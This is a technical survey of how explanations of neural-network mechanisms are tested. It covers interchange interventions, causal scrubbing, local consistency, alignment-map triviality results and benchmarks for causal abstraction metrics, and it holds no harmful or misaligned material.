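### Three tests that disagree

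Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev compared three ways to test an explanation, meaning an algorithm and a list of which network parts correspond to its variables. They found that each test passes some explanations that another rejects.

Interchange interventions compare only the final outputs of the network and the algorithm, because comparing the values in between would require A. Each swap takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially, so in practice people test only a sample. An algorithm can pass even if it includes steps the network doesn't carry out. For example, if the network's output is constant, an algorithm that does an elaborate calculation, ignores the result and outputs the same constant will pass.

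Early versions of the method swapped only one variable at a time, which misses worse mistakes. Suppose a network checks five times whether x is between 5 and 10 and outputs the majority verdict. In a false explanation of this network, two parts check whether x is at least 5, two check whether x is at most 10, and one checks both, and the output is True if at least four parts are True. No single swap exposes the error, but swapping both "at least 5" parts can. With 1 as the base and 18 as the source, the explanation then has four True parts and predicts True, while all five checks in the network still give False.

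**Causal scrubbing**, a method from Redwood Research, makes only swaps that should change nothing if the explanation is correct. If the algorithm depends on the first pair only through whether its members are equal, then on the input 3, 3, 5, 7 we can take the values of the first comparison's neurons from a run on 8, 8, 2, 9. The method also replaces everything the explanation treats as irrelevant with values from random inputs. It then compares the network's average output or performance before and after these changes.

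Before swapping, causal scrubbing copies parts of the network until every path from input to output is separate. Suppose the input feeds p and q, p also feeds q, and both feed the output. There are three paths, so the separated version can mix values from three different inputs, while swaps in the original can mix only two. Separating the paths makes some tests harder to pass, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

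An explanation always passes if its algorithm copies the whole input from node to node and does all the computation at the end. Such an explanation treats every detail of the input as important, so it permits no swaps, and the network's output can't change. Comparing averages is another weakness, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

**Locally consistent abstractions** apply Jenner's original condition one node at a time. For each variable of the algorithm, we take the activations that feed the matching part of the network. Running that part and then applying A must give the same value as applying A to those activations and then running the algorithm's step. This compares values inside the computation, so it needs an explicit A. We can train A, but it must leave the final output unchanged. Otherwise, A could map every output to one value, leaving nothing to explain. The check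 takes computation linear in the size of the network and the algorithm, plus the training, and a correct explanation may fail the check if the training fails.

This test can accept an incomplete explanation. For example, a network might average the results of two copies of the same circuit. An explanation that mentions only one copy can pass, because on ordinary runs the average equals each copy's result. But an interchange intervention on that copy would change the average by only half as much as the explanation predicts.

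Jenner read the two output-based tests as checking that an explanation includes every mechanism that matters, while allowing it to include imaginary ones. Local consistency rules out imaginary mechanisms but allows omissions, and full causal abstraction rules out both. He didn't conclude that everyone should use the strictest test, because he was unsure what "matters" should mean when we care only about a particular range of inputs. If nobody will intervene on the network, it isn't obvious that an explanation has to include the second copy.

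A commenter on the comparison disagreed about the role of the copied paths, arguing that they let people state more precise claims, such as that one component matters only to one later component. The commenter also thought people should be free to rewrite a network's graph before explaining it, because its usual components may not be the right units. Jenner replied that if arbitrary rewrites are allowed, an explanation is no longer a precise claim about the original computation. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know about the network's internal structure.

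### Measuring approximate agreement

As the commenter on *Research agenda* objected, abstractions nearly always leak, so almost any claim about a trained network will fail some exact test. Geiger and colleagues' measure of partial agreement requires choosing a distance between abstract states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way to summarise the distances. IIA counts a swap as right if the outputs are equal and wrong otherwise, then takes the average. Other researchers have used the worst case instead of the average.

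The choice of error measure matters even for addition. One of Geiger and colleagues' calculations amounts to keeping only the last digits of two numbers and adding them without dropping the carry. The result is 10 too high for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, so this abstraction is right 55% of the time. Its average error is 4.5, and its maximum error is 10. Someone who reports one of these figures should explain why it suits the purpose.

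The result of a test also depends on where the error is measured. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, with 64-bit numbers, and the explanation is the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. The motion is chaotic, so tiny differences grow quickly. Local consistency compares the simulations one step at a time and adds up the errors, which stay small. But after a long enough run, tests that compare final outputs show no relation between the two simulations.

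By any ordinary standard the two programs use the same algorithm, so the local measure is the better way to judge the explanation here. But someone who wants to predict the pendulum's position needs to know the global error. The counter's remainder after division by 5 also has a small local error and a large global one.

### Checking internal states and outputs together

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, proposed measuring both kinds of error. They borrowed from abstract interpretation the idea of pairing A with a map γ from abstract states back to detailed ones. They cut the network and its explanation into the same number of components and set four conditions, which they call axioms. Each must hold on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

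- **Prefix equivalence:** running the first few components of the network and then abstracting gives the same state as running the same number of components of the explanation.
- **Component equivalence:** the same holds for one component at a time, starting from the network's actual state.
- **Prefix replaceability:** if the explanation replaces the first few components, and γ converts its result back into activations, the network still finishes with the same output.
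- **Component replaceability:** the same holds when the explanation replaces a single component.

Component equivalence is Jenner's consistency condition with a permitted error rate. It gives only a weak guarantee about longer stretches of the computation. If each of 20 components is wrong on 5% of inputs, every input could cause an error in one of them. Palumbo and colleagues therefore test the prefixes separately. For each condition, they count failures on a test set and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for ε.

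Palumbo and colleagues' main case is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained to decide whether 2-SAT formulas are satisfiable. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x0 or not x3", and it is satisfiable if some assignment of True and False to its variables makes every clause true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network was right on 99.76% of test formulas. Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the network's first block turns the symbols into a list of clauses. In the second block, 34 neurons respond to whether particular assignments satisfy the formula, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of them is strongly active.

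The explanation of the first block predicted the correct clauses on every test formula when "x0 or x3" and "x3 or x0" counted as the same clause. When order counted, its error rate was 85%. Order doesn't affect whether a formula is satisfiable, so these errors aren't a flaw in the explanation. But the error rate can depend heavily on which states we decide in advance to treat as the same.

The 34 neurons have two candidate descriptions. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of assignments and becomes active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which also allow an assignment to make a neuron less active. The simple lists got the neurons' joint state wrong on 30.9% of formulas, compared with 18.2% for the trees. But when each description replaced the network's own calculation up to that layer, the simple lists changed the final answer on only 0.3% of formulas,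 compared with 1.3% for the trees. The simple lists would therefore score better on a test of outputs alone, even though they are worse at predicting what the neurons do.

The low error rates under replacement depend on the choice of γ as well as on the explanation. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but chose a γ that set active neurons to 2. Without this boost, replacement changed the answer on 13.5% of formulas for the lists and 24.9% for the trees.

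Palumbo and colleagues also tested a well-known explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. According to this explanation, the network turns the numbers into sines and cosines and combines them with trigonometric identities. Nanda and colleagues had supported it in 2023 with evidence about single components. Palumbo and colleagues added the tests of prefixes, and the explanation passed with no mismatches. But its intermediate values are continuous, so the tests need a rule for when two values count as equal. For the middle component, Palumbo and colleagues treated two states as equal if they had the same later effects. When they rounded to one decimal place instead, the internal comparison failed on every input. Defining equality by later effects makes the internal check much closer to a check of outputs, which the first two axioms were supposed to improve on.

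### Many definitions as one commuting square

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, showed that many of the competing definitions have the same form. They start from queries, the questions that one can put to a model. One query asks for the output given the input, and another asks for the output given the input and a value that we force on some variable. If Q is a query to the detailed model and Q′ is the matching query to the abstract one, the requirement is

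A(Q(x)) = Q′(A(x)) for every input x to the query.

This is the consistency condition with queries in place of steps. In category theory, a family of maps that makes all such squares commute is a natural transformation. The definitions differ in which queries they include and how they match them. Constructive abstraction allows us to force any values on a cluster of variables. Lorenz and Tull's interchange abstraction is weaker because it allows only values that arise on some input. A network can satisfy this weaker condition and still behave unpredictably when we set its neurons to values that no input produces.

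Lorenz and Tull's framework also suggests a stronger definition, in which the squares commute for each mechanism and not just for queries about the whole model. This resembles an exact form of local consistency. They characterise it mathematically but leave open how often it holds in typical examples. In practice, the paper is useful for turning a dispute over the right definition of abstraction into a more specific question about which interventions an explanation has to get right. It doesn't provide a new way to test a trained network.

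### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

All of these tests need a proposed algorithm, and nobody has one for most of what a language model does. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) instead asked whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

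Nobody can list all those networks, so their method samples some. It changes parts of each network that don't affect the task, which should produce variants with the same algorithm. It then measures how close two networks are by how well a linear map can turn one's internal activations into the other's. If networks 1 and 2 share an algorithm, a variant of network 1 should be closer to network 1 about half the time and closer to network 2 the other half. The resulting score, congruity, is 1 if the variants show this even split and 0 if they are always closer to the network they came from.

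Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

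They then compared language models that identify the indirect object in a sentence. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and that the Pythia models share a different one. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. Pythia models of very different sizes matched, so Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one.

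The method depends on knowing which parts of the network are irrelevant to the task, so someone still has to find the circuit. Sun and Toneva also proved that similarity of activations limits how different two algorithms can be, but the limit is loose when an algorithm's implementations vary widely. Middling congruity scores are hard to interpret. Sun and Toneva measured a congruity of 0.48 between GPT-2's general next-word prediction and its identification of parts of speech, and used this as the baseline for finding closer matches. In the test with known answers, networks that sorted in different ways had a similar score.

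## Ruling out abstractions that say nothing

Every deterministic computation, including the twelve-state counter, has two abstractions that satisfy the consistency condition but explain nothing. One keeps the whole memory state, and the other maps every state to the same abstract state. A useful definition has to exclude both, along with other uninformative abstractions that are harder to recognise.

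### The least informative abstraction that is still enough

Jenner's first remedy was to state in advance which information the abstraction must keep. We can write this information as a partition P₀ of the states, for example into those where the counter is divisible by 4 and those where it isn't. We then choose the abstraction that keeps the least information among the consistent ones that determine P₀. This excludes the abstraction that keeps nothing, and it allows the one that keeps everything only if no smaller abstraction is consistent and determines P₀.

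Jenner proved that there is always exactly one such abstraction that cannot lose any more detail. Let C turn a partition P into a partition C(P) that groups m with n if P groups m with n and f(m) with f(n). C(P) therefore records the current group and the next one. P satisfies the consistency condition exactly when C(P) = P, because the current group then determines the next. C also preserves order, meaning that if Q is at least as informative as P, then C(Q) is at least as informative as C(P).

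The partitions at least as informative as P₀ form a complete lattice, meaning that any collection of them has a least upper bound, which combines all their information, and a greatest lower bound, which keeps only the information they share. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, an order-preserving operation on a complete lattice has a least fixed point, the least element that the operation leaves unchanged. The fixed points of C are the consistent abstractions that determine P₀, so exactly one of them keeps the least information.

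In a finite system, we can find it by starting from P₀ and applying C until nothing changes. For "divisible by 4", we start with the group {0, 4, 8} and a group of the other nine states. The states 3, 7 and 11 step into {0, 4, 8}, so we split them off. Then 2, 6 and 10 step into {3, 7, 11}, so we split them off. This leaves 1, 5 and 9, and no further splits are necessary. The states in each of the four groups have the same remainder on division by 4.

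For "at least 6", we start with two groups, 0 to 5 and 6 to 11. The first round splits off 5 and 11, because their next step crosses into the other group. The next round splits off 4 and 10, and after five rounds every state is alone in its group. Tracking this yes-or-no property through the run therefore requires the entire counter. In general, two states stay in the same group exactly when they agree on the property now and after every later step.

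Computer scientists use the same method to minimise finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. They first separate accepting states from rejecting ones, then split a group whenever some symbol takes two of its members to different groups. The counter is an automaton with only one symbol.

Abstract interpretation has a similar result for completeness, the property that an abstract calculation loses no precision. Giacobazzi, Ranzato and Scozzari proved in 2000 that, under mild conditions, any set of abstract values has a complete shell, the smallest enlargement that makes it complete for a given operation. For the signs of whole numbers under addition, the complete shell is the set of intervals. To determine whether x + c is positive for every c, we need to know whether x is greater than −c, so we add values such as "greater than 3" and, for negative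 sums, "less than 3". Combining these gives all the intervals. Intervals are enough because the smallest and largest members of two sets determine the smallest and largest sums.

Jenner didn't think the theorem mattered much in practice. People usually accept approximate consistency, and then consistency, keeping the required information, and minimality become competing goals. He later told a commenter that he had become much less convinced that minimal abstractions were useful for anything.

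### An abstraction that finishes the computation

Minimality fails completely if we care only about the final output. Suppose the counter has a second field, r, that holds the number of steps left. Each step adds 1 to m and subtracts 1 from r, and the run stops when r reaches 0. We want to know whether the final value of m will be divisible by 4.

Let A be the answer to "is m + r divisible by 4?" The final number is m + r, wrapped at 12, and wrapping doesn't affect divisibility by 4. A step leaves the answer unchanged, so f′ does nothing and the diagram commutes. This abstraction keeps only the answer, so no abstraction that predicts the final answer can keep less. It has two abstract states, compared with four when we tracked divisibility through the run, but it no longer describes any counting.

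The black-box abstraction does the same for every computation that stops. If it keeps only what we wanted to know about the output, it is the unique minimal abstraction. Jenner concluded from this that a good abstraction map must itself be simple, meaning that it has a short description or takes little computation.

A simplicity requirement might not exclude the map on this counter, since adding r to m is easier than taking r steps. Perhaps the map should be allowed, because noticing that m + r never changes teaches you something about how the counter works. For a neural network, we generally don't know such a shortcut, so A would have to run all the remaining layers.

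### Matching any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction looks safer because the network and the algorithm must respond alike when we swap their internal values. But these tests usually allow an alignment map, an invertible re-description of the activations, and a complicated alignment map can also do the work that we meant to attribute to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any alignment map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

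- **Countable inputs:** we could list all possible inputs one after another, as we can with strings of text or digital images.
- **No lost information:** in every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- **Reachable outputs:** from every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output, without a tie.
- **Enough room:** we can assign the algorithm's variables to separate neurons in an order that fits the layers, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
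- **Correctness:** the network gives the right answer on every input.

The theorem covers interchange interventions, including those that take values from runs that already contain a swap. The proof uses the fact that a single real number can hold an unlimited amount of information. There are only countably many inputs and swaps, so each layer has only countably many activation patterns. We can therefore re-describe the layer so that each new coordinate alone identifies the whole pattern. Any coordinate we assign to a variable of the algorithm then determines that variable's value. The leftover coordinate stores the values of the earlier variables.

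Suppose we swap one coordinate, such as the one assigned to the first comparison in the hierarchical equality task, the task of deciding whether (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4). The new combination of coordinates mixes two runs and matches no pattern that the layer produces by itself, so we are free to choose which activations it stands for. If the algorithm outputs True after the swap, we choose activations from which the network outputs True. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and because the network is continuous, there are uncountably many of them, so there are always enough to choose from. Repeating this layer by layer gives a perfect match between the algorithm and the network.

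The alignment map in this proof is in effect an enormous lookup table filled in by consulting the algorithm. The construction also needs infinitely precise numbers, which real networks don't have. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether anyone could find such a map for a real network.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of alignment map. The first left the neurons as they were and searched for the best ones to swap. The second was linear, essentially a rotation. The third was a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it.

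The first experiments used small three-layer networks trained on hierarchical equality to over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was much lower in the third layer than in the first two, which would normally suggest that the comparisons are no longer available there as separate variables. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA on untrained networks with random weights. These networks can't solve the task, and their inputs are real numbers, so the experiment goes beyond what the theorem covers.

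One candidate algorithm, which copied the first object and did all its computation afterwards, was hard to match. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the reversible network was too small, since the hidden layers did appear to contain the first object's identity.

The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights and intervened in the middle layer. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million had learned the task. But with non-linear maps, untrained models of every size reached 100% IIA.

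For the largest model, they also measured the scores throughout training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer alignment map scored almost 100% from the start of training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores later in training. Linear maps came close only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance.

Sutter and colleagues emphasised that even if a perfect map exists, it may not be learnable from limited data or work on new inputs. IIA was low when they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another. The high scores had also come from examples held out from training, so testing on new names exposed a problem that testing on new examples of the same kind had missed.

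### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades. Suppose we list the states a rock passes through in a minute and the states of a program during one run, then pair them in order. If any pairing counts, the rock has run the program. Hilary Putnam and John Searle used triviality arguments of this kind against simple accounts of when a physical system carries out a computation. David Chalmers replied that a computation's state has several components, that each must correspond to a separate part of the system, and that the causal relations between those parts must match the computation too.

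Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger triviality argument, because it applies even when the parts and their causal relations match. They still accept the permissive definition, because someone with a suitable alignment map can control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, and they see no reason to ask more of a minimal account of implementation. But they argue that not every true claim about implementation is a good explanation.

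One of their examples is a circuit for hierarchical equality that compares the first pair of objects but computes the final answer directly from all four, without comparing the second pair separately. We can still recover the second comparison, since it is True exactly when the first comparison and the final answer agree. Replacing the final answer with this recovered value is an invertible re-description, so the circuit counts as an implementation of the usual algorithm with two comparisons. But to set the first comparison to False, we also have to change the rule that computes the final answer, so that it becomes True when the second pair is unequal. Most people would hesitate to say that this circuit compares the second pair. A modest limit on the complexity of re-descriptions would not exclude this one, because it takes only one logic gate.

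Geiger and colleagues say that generalisation is missing. We rarely want to explain behaviour on only a fixed list of inputs. If a child has learned to compare shapes and faces by the two-comparison algorithm, we expect the child to succeed with up and down arrows too, as long as the child can tell them apart. An explanation of a network should support the same sort of prediction, which requires the network to use the same internal comparison for new objects. A lookup table built for the old objects gives us no reason to expect this.

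They are also reassured that the maps are hard to find, writing that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. In Sutter and colleagues' main results, this was true only of the algorithm that copied the first object. Reversible networks learned maps for the other algorithms, so the difficulty of learning maps offers less protection than they suggest.

### Which maps to allow

Allowing only linear maps blocks the construction in the proof, and on the language models it gave a more believable picture of training. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, which is sometimes false. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and its size to store the symbol's position. They knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model,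 but a linear test would miss such variables if they existed. The linear maps' IIA was also sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task themselves.

A penalty for complexity is closer to what Jenner proposed. It would allow a curved map if the map improved IIA enough to justify the added complexity, but nobody has a principled way to decide how large the penalty should be. Researchers had the same dispute over probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and never resolved it. Some corrected for how much a probe could memorise, and others reported accuracy and complexity together. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the choice has to depend on the case. An untrained network is a useful control whatever the choice. The eight-layer map scored about the same on the largest Pythia model before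 and after training, so its score is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

Testing generalisation to held-out inputs avoids having to choose a class of maps by their form. It checks directly whether the explanation predicts anything new, but someone has to decide what counts as new, and that depends on the claim. In the experiment with names, the maps failed when the names changed. That was a fair test of a claim about sentence structure, which should hold whatever the names are, but a claim about particular names would need a different test.

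### Keeping concepts in their own blocks

Another option is to restrict which activations a map may mix. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start with a correct abstraction in which each concept has its own block of coordinates, and ask which re-descriptions are guaranteed to preserve this arrangement. Any invertible re-description keeps the predictions correct if we translate the interventions along with the states. It is harder to ensure that each concept still depends only on its own block, and that setting the concept still means setting the block to fixed values.

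For example, suppose two bits x₁ and x₂ each represent a separate concept. We replace x₁ with y₁, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree, and keep x₂ as y₂. Recovering the first concept now requires both new bits, and setting x₁ to 0 means copying y₂ into y₁ rather than setting y₁ to a fixed value. The circuit that never compares the second pair involves the same kind of mixing.

Zaghw and colleagues proved that the safe re-descriptions are exactly those that rearrange information within each block and then optionally move the coordinates, updating the record of which coordinates belong to which concept. These re-descriptions preserve every abstraction built on the blocks. Any other re-description breaks at least one, though it may preserve others. For example, if a concept depends only on whether two bits differ, flipping both bits whenever a bit from another block is 1 doesn't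 affect the concept.

Unlike linearity, this restriction allows any invertible map inside a block, however complicated, and forbids even simple mixing between blocks. But it assumes we already have the right blocks and a correct abstraction. If we treated a whole layer as one block, we could again rearrange everything in it.

Their experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, on synthetic data with two known concepts. They trained one reference model and ten others, each with two blocks of two coordinates, and kept the four of the ten that reconstructed the data well enough. They changed a concept by editing a block in the reference model, then used fitted linear maps (plus a constant shift) to transfer the edit to the other four. The normalised error against the correct result was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.007 in the reference model. The transfer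 worked, but under favourable conditions, because the networks' structure matched the way the data were generated and they used labelled concepts to identify the blocks.

### Testing the tests

Even with a sensible map, a test may fail to detect a wrong explanation. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of ten systems whose correct high-level explanations are known, including a gas of simulated particles, a predator–prey model, the MOS 6502 processor and a small transformer compiled from a sorting program. For each system, the researchers also made broken versions of the explanation and checked whether more than thirty metrics could distinguish them from the correct one. Metrics based on interventions did best. Agreement between outputs, or between the information in internal states, was not a reliable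 sign of a valid explanation.

They then designed six failures that are invisible in ordinary runs or appear only under particular interventions. IIA detected two of them, and their own metric, Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six. Causal Abstraction Error sets one or more of the explanation's variables to chosen values, sets the matching parts of the detailed system to compatible values, and measures how much the results differ. It also disturbs the parts that the explanation leaves out, to check that they don't matter. Without this last step, the metric missed two failures, one with a hidden common cause and one in which an omitted variable affected the result. In most of the ten main systems the explanation leaves nothing out, so the evidence for this step comes mainly from the designed failures.

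About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations. An error that affects a fraction p of cases takes on the order of 1/p interventions to find. In the sorting program, the false explanation failed only when the first item was the smallest, so the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. If an explanation fails in one case in a thousand, 30 random interventions will miss the failure about 97% of the time.

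Causal Abstraction Error takes the abstraction map as given, and Méloux and colleagues warn that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof would probably fail, because its leftover coordinates store a record of the earlier variables, and the proof guarantees nothing if we overwrite those coordinates with noise. We don't know whether some other contrived map could pass, because the benchmark tested wrong explanations with hand-built maps and did not search for maps designed to defeat the metric.
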